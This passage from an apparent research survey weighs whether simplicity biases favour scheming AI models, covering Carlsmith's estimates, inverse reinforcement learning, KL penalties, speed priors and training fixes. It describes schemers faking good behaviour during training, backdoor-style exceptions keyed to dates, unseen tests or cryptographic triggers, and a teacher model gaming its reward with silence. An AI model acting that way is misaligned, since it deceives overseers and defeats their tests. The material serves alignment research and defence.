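Carlsmith doubts that a schemer's simpler goal would save many parameters. If a model with a trillion parameters uses 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complicated as honesty, each concept takes about a million parameters. A schemer whose goal took only one parameter would therefore save at most about a million, or a millionth of the model's capacity.

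Even this overstates the saving, because a schemer also has to understand honesty to fake it. Once the concept is in the world model, the goal only needs to point to it. Carlsmith compares "pleasure" with "wabi-sabi", the Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent beauty. Wabi-sabi may be harder to represent, but "go for that" is the same instruction whichever concept "that" refers to. If simpler concepts come earlier in some internal list, pleasure might be number 15 and wabi-sabi number 125,355. Those numbers take about 4 and 17 bits to write, a difference of 13 bits. In a model with 2⁵⁰ concepts, 50 bits are enough to point to any of them. At one parameter per bit, those 50 bits would use one twenty-billionth of the parameters in a trillion-parameter model.

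Whether 50 bits is a small saving depends on how training favours simplicity. Carlsmith distinguishes two possibilities. A simpler goal might free parameters that the model can use to earn more reward, in which case 50 parameters out of a trillion hardly matter. Or training might prefer simple solutions regardless of reward, in which case a goal that takes 50 fewer bits starts out 2⁵⁰ (about a quadrillion) times more probable. Anyone who relies on 25 extra bits to rule out the date exception can't dismiss 50 bits as negligible.

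A better reply is that the schemer has to do extra reasoning about when to behave well and when to stop. Hubinger's formula treats the optimisation procedure as the same for every system, but Carlsmith suggests that this reasoning might need extra parameters. If it took more than 50 bits to specify, the schemer would lose its advantage. However, a good general planner might work out the strategy without any stored instructions.

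A similar dispute concerns the world model. Defenders of the argument say that the simplest system might store little more than the laws of physics and work everything else out as it runs. The schemer would then work out what the trainers want when it needed to, while a well-meaning system would have to store their objective in its weights. But the well-meaning system could store "find out what the trainers want and do it" and also work out the details as it runs.

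Carlsmith also finds the argument's predictions implausible. If training searches hard for the simplest long-term goal, and that goal is "maximise hydrogen", a system trained to collect gold coins should end up trying to maximise hydrogen instead. If goals that matter in training are simpler for the system to adopt, as one could reply, then the intended goal is simpler too. And if training keeps simplifying a schemer's goal after the schemer starts to behave well, good behaviour doesn't protect the goal, so the schemer has less reason to scheme.

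Carlsmith puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed system that is somewhat above human level, understands its situation and is trained with present methods. Simplicity contributes little to that figure. Carlsmith guesses that the disadvantage of a schemer's extra reasoning substantially outweighs the advantage of its simpler goal.

### Inferring values from behaviour

Trainers could try to avoid specifying human values by having a system infer them from what people do, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. Since people make mistakes, the system has to infer both a reward function R and a planner p. The reward function scores every action by how much the person values it. The planner turns R into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. The pair (p, R) is compatible with the person's behaviour π if p(R) = π.

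Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), show that a preference for short descriptions doesn't find the right pair. They assume that the system already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more observation can't help. For a person who plays chess and often loses, the table gives five explanations that fit every move and, for each, what a system would do if it maximised the inferred reward on the person's behalf.

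| Planner | Reward | The system would |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to win, with limited foresight and typical blunders | Winning | Play to win |
| Always takes the action with the highest reward | 1 for exactly the moves this person makes, 0 for others | Copy the person, blunders included |
| Makes these moves whatever the reward is | 0 for everything | Do anything at all |
| Always takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 for exactly the moves this person makes, 0 for others | Make any move the person wouldn't |
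| Does what the first planner would do for the opposite reward | Losing | Play to lose |

The second explanation is the perfect planner that values doing exactly this. It is short because, given any compatible pair (p, R), a program can apply p to R to get the behaviour π, and then needs only a few more lines to give each action in π a reward of 1 and choose the action with the highest reward. If those lines take c bits, the perfect-planner explanation is at most c bits longer than any compatible pair, including the shortest. The same is true of the third and fourth explanations, with slightly different extra lines.

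Suppose the shortest program for the person's behaviour takes 10 million bits and c is 200. The perfect planner takes at most about 10,000,200 bits. No compatible pair can take much less than 10 million, because applying its planner to its reward produces the behaviour.

The theorem leaves open whether the sensible explanation is longer. Perhaps the shortest way to generate a person's behaviour is to run their actual values through their biases, which would make the sensible pair about as short as the degenerate ones. Mindermann and Armstrong conjecture that it is longer, because it also has to specify which actions are mistakes and how bad they are, and the behaviour alone doesn't contain that information. They point out that irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and a full account of human bias would have to include such details.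 People also disagree about which choices are mistakes. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people's reports of their own values changed with the order of the questions. If specifying the mistakes took 5,000 bits, the perfect planner would start out about 2⁴⁸⁰⁰ times more probable than the sensible pair.

The fifth explanation doesn't depend on the conjecture. Reversing both the planner and the reward takes only a few extra instructions, so the reversed pair is always about as short as the sensible one. If those instructions took 10 bits, a learner that picked the shorter pair would choose correctly, but one that sampled a pair in proportion to its prior weight would play to lose about once in a thousand draws.

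All of this depends on the description language. Mindermann and Armstrong exclude contrived languages by requiring that simple operations, such as applying a planner or reversing a sign, have short programs. They conclude that the system needs "normative assumptions", for example about which rewards people are likely to have. People must already share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being irrational.

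### Staying close to an imitator

Developers can also try to keep a system close to human behaviour without specifying human values. They first train an imitator to predict what people would do. Then they train the system to earn reward, with a penalty on the KL divergence between its behaviour and the imitator's. Language-model developers commonly use a penalty like this.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that penalising an RL agent for departing from an imitator's policy gives only weak protection if the imitator is an ideal Bayesian learner with Solomonoff's prior. This is because behaviour with nearly maximal reward has a short description. A program for it only needs to define the reward and search for actions that produce a lot of it, however elaborate the resulting plan.

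Take any program that the imitator uses to predict people, and change it so that it makes the same predictions until some event E happens for the first time and chooses high-reward actions afterwards. The new program is an exception rule. Its extra length is at most

Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ) + d.

K(U) is the complexity of the reward and K(E) is that of the event. In the third term, v is the search's target reward and ξ is the probability the imitator assigns to everything that has happened so far; the search requires their product. The constant d covers the search itself. The data can't count against the new program, because E has never happened, so the imitator gives that program at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the original.

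When E does happen, the system can switch to high-reward behaviour, which adds about Δ bits of KL divergence in total, however long the behaviour continues. Suppose Δ is 600 and the system takes a million actions. Even a limit of 0.001 bits per action would allow 1,000 bits in total, which is more than enough for the switch.

The averaging learner in the date example also assigned a tiny probability to harm on any particular day. The risk is small if the learner only acts on its own predictions, but a system trained to maximise reward can search for improbable actions and make them probable.

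More human data hardly helps, because it excludes only events that have already happened, and some simple events are always still to come. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

They also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an openly available language model. Mixtral played a student in a written conversation, and the system they trained played the teacher. The teacher earned reward when a separate model rated the student's replies as positive. They limited the teacher's total divergence from ordinary Mixtral over a conversation of 256 tokens (short pieces of text) to 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others.

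With a divergence limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student then did the same, and the rating model gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the divergence came from the first few silent turns. After those, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so the teacher could stay silent while adding little divergence. With a limit of 10 nats, the teacher did the same less consistently. In longer conversations with the same total limit, silence was at least as common. GPT-3.5, as judge, preferred ordinary Mixtral's conversations to the 10-nat teacher's 85% of the time and to the 20-nat teacher's 89%.

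A limit of 10 nats allows a system to do consistently what its imitator would do in about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly answers a student with silence in even one in 22,000 real conversations. So the imitator probably assigned this behaviour too high a probability, as the theory predicts for simple behaviour. The experiment doesn't test the claim that high-reward behaviour generally has a short description, because silence would be simple whether or not it earned reward. Mixtral is also far from an ideal Bayesian learner.

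The proposed remedy is a more cautious imitator. It considers all the hypotheses that are reasonably probable and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. These probabilities can add up to less than one, and the imitator asks a person for help with the remaining probability. If people never take an action and the true hypothesis is among those considered, that action gets a probability of zero, so the KL penalty rules it out completely. Nobody yet knows how to build such an imitator for a large model.

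### Abilities and values

The bias towards simple functions helps networks apply their abilities to new inputs. An argument written in 2026 at Goodfire AI, an interpretability company, gives two reasons to expect that this bias will not help them apply good values in the same way.

First, general ability lowers almost any training loss, but the intended values often don't give the lowest loss. If trainers meant to teach a model weather records but gave it the Spanish Wikipedia instead, it would still learn something useful. Learning the intended values requires a signal aimed at them specifically, and any error in that signal favours different values. Given ten million calculus problems, a system with human-like empathy might spend part of its effort wondering whether this was the best thing it could be doing, and it would then score below a system that only did calculus.

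Second, capable systems tend to correct errors in their abilities but not in their values. Imagine a model that has wrongly learned that answers involving logarithms usually begin with a 2. When it designs a bridge, its calculations disagree, and it can trace the mistake. If training has also left it with a desire to make people depend on it, no calculation fails as a result, and the model would judge that desire by the values it already has. Similarly, people try to calm down before an exam because adrenaline helps in physical danger but not with algebra, yet they don't give up contraception just because it defeats the evolutionary purpose of sex.

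Carlsmith also argues that a preference for simple theories works in science because patterns in the world tend to be simple. Unless there are objective moral facts, there is no true goal for a simple one to match, so the success of simplicity in science gives little reason to trust it when choosing goals.

The Goodfire argument includes no experiments, and its first reason is more about fit than description length. If the intended values have a shorter description than the better-scoring alternative, a stronger penalty could still select them, as it did with the flattering answers when λ was above 2.8. The second reason is harder to answer with a penalty, because a penalty acts only during training and the correction would have to come afterwards.

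### What pretraining makes cheap to describe

A language model trained on human text starts its later training with thousands of human concepts already learned, and a code based on that text gives the common ones short names. If one in 10,000 references to concepts is to honesty, naming it takes about 13 bits, so "be honest" could be one of the shortest rules available. Human text also contains many comments about what people wanted and where they went wrong, which could supply some of the assumptions that Mindermann and Armstrong found missing.

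Pretraining also shortens the descriptions of several rival rules, because people write a great deal about flattery, keeping the boss happy and pretending to be loyal. But when the competing rules all consist of familiar concepts, their lengths differ by only a few bits, and a little data can outweigh that difference. With 1% label noise, honesty can overcome a 13-bit disadvantage against flattery after two examples where they lead to different answers and the graders reward honesty.

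Some researchers see evidence that human values have a short description in Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's 2024 model. It applied recognisable moral judgements in a surprisingly wide range of situations far from its training, including in ways its developers didn't intend. If human values needed a very long description, the model's good behaviour should have been patchier. One researcher who holds this view puts the overall weight of such evidence at only about one bit, enough to double the odds.

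Others are less impressed. They point to GPT-4o and to Sydney, the early persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, whose training produced strange behaviour that nobody wanted. They add that people could still supervise all these models, and that newer ones are harder to judge because they can often recognise tests.

A third group holds that simplicity has almost no effect on how close a system's values are to human ones. A more general system can find more ways to exploit a badly specified objective, while a less general one may memorise good behaviour in familiar situations and fail to repeat it elsewhere. If this group is right, a complexity penalty would remove arbitrary exceptions from harmful goals as readily as from good ones.

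## Changing the measure of simplicity and testing where short rules disagree

When a shortcut rule fits every training example and is shorter than the intended rule, a stronger complexity penalty only increases the shortcut's advantage. Designers can instead change which rules count as short, or collect labels for situations where the short rules disagree.

### Hiding what a rule should not use

A rule can't depend on information the system never receives. Yang, Li and colleagues studied this with language models that solve problems in steps. A standard model writes all its working as one long text, called a chain of thought, and has the whole text so far as input when it adds each token. A recursive model starts a separate text for each subproblem, solves it there and copies only the answer back to the text it came from. The same network writes every text, but its input is only the current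 one.

One example is add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit of every result. The recursive model opens a page for square(double(2)) and, below it, another for double(2). The lower page gives 4, the upper one gives 6 (the last digit of 16), and adding 1 gives 7.

The restriction makes little difference on problems like those in training. A standard model can learn to ignore everything outside the current subproblem, and Yang, Li and colleagues prove that a Transformer can do this with a few extra layers and a constant factor more parameters. The Occam bound therefore changes by only about a constant factor. In their experiments, the recursive model needed fewer examples, but the standard model caught up.

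On unfamiliar problems, however, the standard model can fail because it has learned to use irrelevant text. Suppose that a rule reading the whole text fits the training data, and that it is shorter than every rule that fits the data from the current page alone. Yang, Li and colleagues prove that the shorter rule must depend on text outside the current page:

1. Suppose it didn't. Then it would give the same answers if it saw only the current page.
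2. It would therefore fit the training data from the current page alone.
3. But every rule that does so is longer, which is a contradiction.

So the shorter rule gets at least one subproblem right within a training text but wrong when it appears alone. Trainers could remove the shortcut's length advantage by adding every subproblem to the training data on its own. This wouldn't guarantee the right rule, because a rule can depend on irrelevant text without being shorter than its rivals.

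To test this, the researchers trained six-layer Transformers with about 10.7 million weights on problems whose full working took at most 595 tokens, then tested them on problems with longer working.

| Length of working, as a multiple of the training limit | Recursive model | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.5 to 2 | 99.6% | 14.2% |
| 3 to 5 | 92.4% | 10.1% |
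| Over 5 | 76.4% | 9.7% |

Guessing a digit at random would be right about 10% of the time. Part of the recursive model's decline came from problems that included a page longer than any in training. Without those problems, its accuracy in the last row was 85.0%.

These results don't prove that the standard model had learned a shortcut. The models learned a separate set of weights for each position in the text, and the standard model had no training on positions beyond 595. It might have failed on long texts for that reason alone.

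A second experiment is more convincing because the researchers planted the shortcuts themselves. In one version, a number deep in the working always matched the final answer during training but not in the test. The standard model got 7.0% of the test problems right and gave the planted number on 92.7%, while the recursive model got 87.3% right. Across six such shortcuts, the standard model's accuracy ranged from 0.3% to 14.7%, and the recursive model's from 86.0% to 99.7%.

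The recursive model had no access to the planted shortcuts, because they all lay outside the current page. But a shortcut can also use only relevant information. Suppose a learner is trained on every string of 0s and 1s up to four characters long, and has to accept those with a run of 0s followed by equally many 1s. Only 01 and 0011 qualify, so "accept 01 and 0011" fits the data and may be shorter than a rule that counts. That rule wrongly rejects 000111, and hiding part of the string wouldn't help, since the intended rule needs all of it.

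In the running example, a rule can't make an exception based on the date if the date isn't in its input, so hiding the date in effect raises the length of the exception from 25 bits to infinity. The same method works against shortcuts. If the trainee cashier can't see what customers are wearing, he can't use the rule "turn away anybody in school uniform".

The date is hard to hide completely, because news reports and prices also reveal it approximately. Many systems also need the date, such as one that schedules surgery for a hospital. Designers could split such a system into a planner that reads the date and a checker that sees only a description of each proposed action. The checker couldn't make an exception for certain dates, but the planner still could, and it could leave the harm out of its description. Some harms also depend on the date, such as giving a patient expired medicine.

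### Penalising computing time

A schemer has to work out whether it is still in training, which a well-meaning system doesn't need to do. Some researchers therefore hoped that penalising computing time would favour the well-meaning system, even if the schemer had the shorter description.

A speed prior gives less weight to programs that take longer to run. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, analyse one in which a program p that prints its output in t steps has weight

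2^−|p| / t.

This is equivalent to replacing the program's length with

|p| + log₂ t,

so doubling the running time has the same effect as adding one bit to the program. Jürgen Schmidhuber's original version from 2002 has the weight 2^(−2|p|) / t, up to a constant factor, so a bit of length counts as much as quadrupling the time.

Both priors are computable, unlike Solomonoff's, though neither is practical. Filan and colleagues' prior takes doubly exponential time to compute in general. They prove that it still predicts well when a reasonably fast program generates the data. If that program is deterministic and runs in polynomial time, the number of errors in n predictions grows only in proportion to log n.

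A penalty on the logarithm of running time has almost no effect on a schemer. Suppose a program runs for a billion steps, and checking whether it is in training takes 1,000 more. The check adds log₂(1.000001), or about 0.0000014 bits. A penalty proportional to the number of steps could be much stronger, but it would also discourage useful reasoning. An ordinary network with a fixed number of layers does the same amount of computation whether or not it makes the check, so a time penalty would need an architecture that can stop early. Some recurrent networks learn how many steps to take on each input, with a penalty for taking too many.

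Penalising time can also favour shortcuts. Suppose the trainee cashier needs 100 steps to recognise a school uniform and 1,000 to calculate an age. The 20-bit uniform rule then totals 26.6 and the 60-bit intended rule totals 70.0, so the gap grows from 40 to 43.4. Similarly, predicting what a grader will approve of at first glance probably takes less time than working out what the grader would want after careful thought.

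Another argument is that the fastest program for a set of tasks can itself be deceptive. For example, a system might have to handle a huge number of tasks of the form "here are some labelled images, now label this one". A table of all the answers would be enormous, so the fastest solution might be to run a learning algorithm on the examples and use the model it finds.

The time penalty favours a quick learning algorithm, but a quick search doesn't necessarily find a quick model. The algorithm might search for simple models instead, because real data tend to have simple patterns. If it does, and the simplest model for one of the tasks is a schemer, the fastest program for the whole set of tasks will run a schemer on that task. The whole set can be treated as a single varied task, so the fastest solution to a single task can also be deceptive.

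Critics doubt that the fastest program would learn anything while it runs, because people use machine learning when they don't know how to write a direct solution, and a direct solution would usually be faster. Defenders reply that some sets of problems are too varied for a direct solution to be faster. For example, a search that keeps moving downhill is hard to beat at finding the lowest point of an arbitrary bowl-shaped function. The argument shows that penalising the outer program's time isn't enough if the models it finds can be slow, but it doesn't prove that a suitable set of tasks exists or that present networks work this way.

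### Asking where the candidates disagree

Trainers can keep several rules that fit the data and ask people about cases where those rules disagree, instead of relying on a penalty to choose one rule. In the opening example, the data lacked twenty kinds of situation, so 2²⁰ (about a million) rules fit it. If half of these rules permit an action and half forbid it, one correct label eliminates half of them. If every input splits the remaining rules evenly, 10 correct labels leave 1,024 rules and 20 leave one.

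Trainers first have to find candidate rules. Ordinary training tends to find the same simple function repeatedly, so training several networks separately may not help. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) instead train one network with several outputs, called heads. All the heads have to fit the labelled training data, but a second term in the loss pushes their predictions towards statistical independence on unlabelled inputs from the new setting. The term doesn't push them to give opposite answers, because a head that reversed another's answers would still be using the same feature.

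In their example, every cow in the training data stands on grass and every camel stands on sand. One head might learn to recognise the animal and another the background. The method then selects the unlabelled images on which the heads disagree most, such as a cow in a desert, for a person to label. The head with the most correct answers becomes the final classifier.

Lee and colleagues tested this on Sagawa and colleagues' bird photographs, but removed all the training images in which the bird and the background didn't match, so the background perfectly predicted the type of bird in training. With two heads, the method got 82.4% right on the worst group, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary pair of networks. Using labels to choose the better of the two ordinary networks raised accuracy only to 36.0%, since neither had learned the intended rule well. With four labels, the method beat two alternatives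 that retrained on 128 labelled images from the new setting.

The method also did well at detecting tumours in images from a hospital that wasn't in the labelled data. It got 90.4% right, and the best of five other methods got 86.7%. Results on photographs of celebrities were weaker. When the researchers used worst-group accuracy to tune the settings, the method reached only 55.0% on the worst group, while the best competing method reached 81.1%.

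This approach fails if the intended rule isn't among the candidates. Two heads might learn the background and the colour of the sky, and trainers would then use the labels to select the better shortcut. More heads help only if they find more of the rules that fit the training data. In a simple test with points on a plane, 20 heads covered the whole range of straight-line boundaries that fitted the data, but nobody can check whether the heads of a large network cover every rule that fits. Trainers can at least test the selected rule on further labelled examples and reject it if it does badly.

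Wrong labels can also eliminate the intended rule. If 1% of labels are wrong at random, there is an 18% chance of at least one error in 20 labels. If people make mistakes independently, asking three of them about each input and taking the majority answer reduces that chance to about 0.6%, but requires 60 labels.

Date exceptions are much harder to eliminate this way, because no input splits them evenly. A situation on 14 March 2061 tests only the rule with an exception on that date, leaving the other 36,524 dates untested. Checking every date in a century would take 36,525 labels instead of about 15. Trainers could start with the dates that have the shortest descriptions, such as the first day of a year, but this would leave the great majority unchecked.

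The unlabelled inputs also have to include the unfamiliar feature. If purple hair is absent from them as well, the heads aren't trained to disagree about it. *Diversify and Disambiguate* used birds on mismatched backgrounds from the test setting. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) describes another method, D-BAT, which starts with an ordinary model and adds new ones one at a time. It too needs unlabelled inputs on which the models can disagree.

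### Broader training data

Trainers can also vary the training situations even if they don't know which rules the system might learn. *Broadening the training set for alignment*, a forum essay, recommends varying both the decisions a system faces and the details around them. New decisions could include whether to help a user copy the system's weights out of its developer's control, or what to do after a strong argument that its goals differ from the ones it was given. The details include the context, the length of the text and how much reasoning the system may do first.

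Varying irrelevant details at random rules out simple exceptions quickly. Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no features, such as purple hair, and each is present in a random half of the simulated situations. One correctly labelled situation then tests about half of the exceptions that depend on a single feature. After ten situations, only about one of the 1,000 exceptions should remain untested.

About 2.6 × 10²³ exceptions need ten features at once, and each has only a one in 1,024 chance of coming up in a given situation. It takes about 55,000 situations for the expected number remaining to fall to one. A complexity penalty is useful here, because naming ten features takes about 80 bits while naming one takes about 10. Random variation is best at removing short exceptions, which a penalty disfavours least.

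The essay says its proposal has had little direct testing on alignment. It also warns that training a system to say it has good goals could backfire if most of its other training rewards something else. A system that reasons well might conclude that it had been misinformed about its goals. The essay's extreme example is a system trained to seek power ruthlessly, then taught at the end to describe itself as a helpful assistant.

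### Training on the worst case

Random variation produces many situations that the system already handles well, while minimax regret training concentrates on those where it does badly. An agent's regret on a game level is the best possible score on that level minus the agent's average score on it. Ordinary training maximises the average score over all levels. Minimax regret training instead minimises the highest regret an opponent could cause by choosing the levels.

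Suppose a mouse scores 1 for reaching the cheese, which is in the top left corner in 99% of levels and somewhere else in the other 1%. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 points on average, so ordinary training that gets within 0.01 of the best average score can produce this mouse. An opponent who chose only the levels with the cheese elsewhere could raise the mouse's regret, the gap between its score and the best possible score, almost to 1.

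*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proves that minimax regret training avoids this failure. If an agent can see the whole level and training brings its worst-case regret within ε of the minimum, its average score is within ε of the best possible on any mixture of the allowed levels. The guarantee doesn't depend on whether the intended rule is short.

The researchers tested this in three maze games. In each game, they varied the share of training levels that separated the intended goal from the shortcut, from one in 100,000 to one in ten, and tried training with no such levels.

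| Game | Intended goal | Shortcut | Share of separating levels that ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Go to the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Go to the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect more keys than needed | About 10% |

Moving the coin in 2% of CoinRun levels was enough to make a large difference, so the share needed varies considerably between games.

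The regret-based methods keep a store of levels on which the agent has high regret and train on those more often. One of them, ACCEL, also creates new levels by randomly changing stored ones. In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method learned the intended goal when 1% of levels separated the two goals, and some did so with fewer. The best combination was ACCEL with exact regret values, which the researchers calculated by solving each maze. It was robust in all three games, even with one separating level in 100,000.

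Usually nobody knows the best possible score, so a practical method has to estimate it. The researchers used the highest score the agent had ever achieved on each level. In Keys and Chests, agents rarely got a high score by chance on the separating levels, so this estimate was too low, the levels seemed less important than they were, and ACCEL did worse than ordinary training. If the training data contained no separating levels, ACCEL could succeed only when its random changes could create some.

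The theorem also requires correct rewards on the separating levels. Minimax training measures regret against the graders' preferences. If the graders prefer flattery in unusual situations, the training gives more weight to those situations and could make the system flatter people more reliably.

### Conditions that nobody can stage

Labelling disagreements, broadening the data and using minimax regret all require examples in which the unwanted rule gives a different answer from the intended one. If the unwanted rule depends on purple hair, trainers can produce such examples with photographs or a simulator. If it makes an exception based on the stated date, they can expose the exception by telling the system that today is 14 March 2061. But if the exception depends on signs of the real date in news and other records, the trainers would have to invent a convincing future world.

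An exception that applies only when nobody is testing the system is even harder to detect. A system that recognised every test would behave well in all of them, so more tests wouldn't reveal the exception. Better simulations help only while the system can't tell them from real use.

Some triggers are mathematically too hard for trainers to produce. Suppose a system behaves badly only when its input contains the prime factors of a particular 2,048-bit number. Trainers who can't factor the number can't create that input, but someone who knows the factors can. A complexity penalty has an advantage over testing here, because writing out an arbitrary 2,048-bit number takes about 2,048 bits, which makes this exception far longer than one for a date. If a short formula produces the number, though, the exception can also be short.
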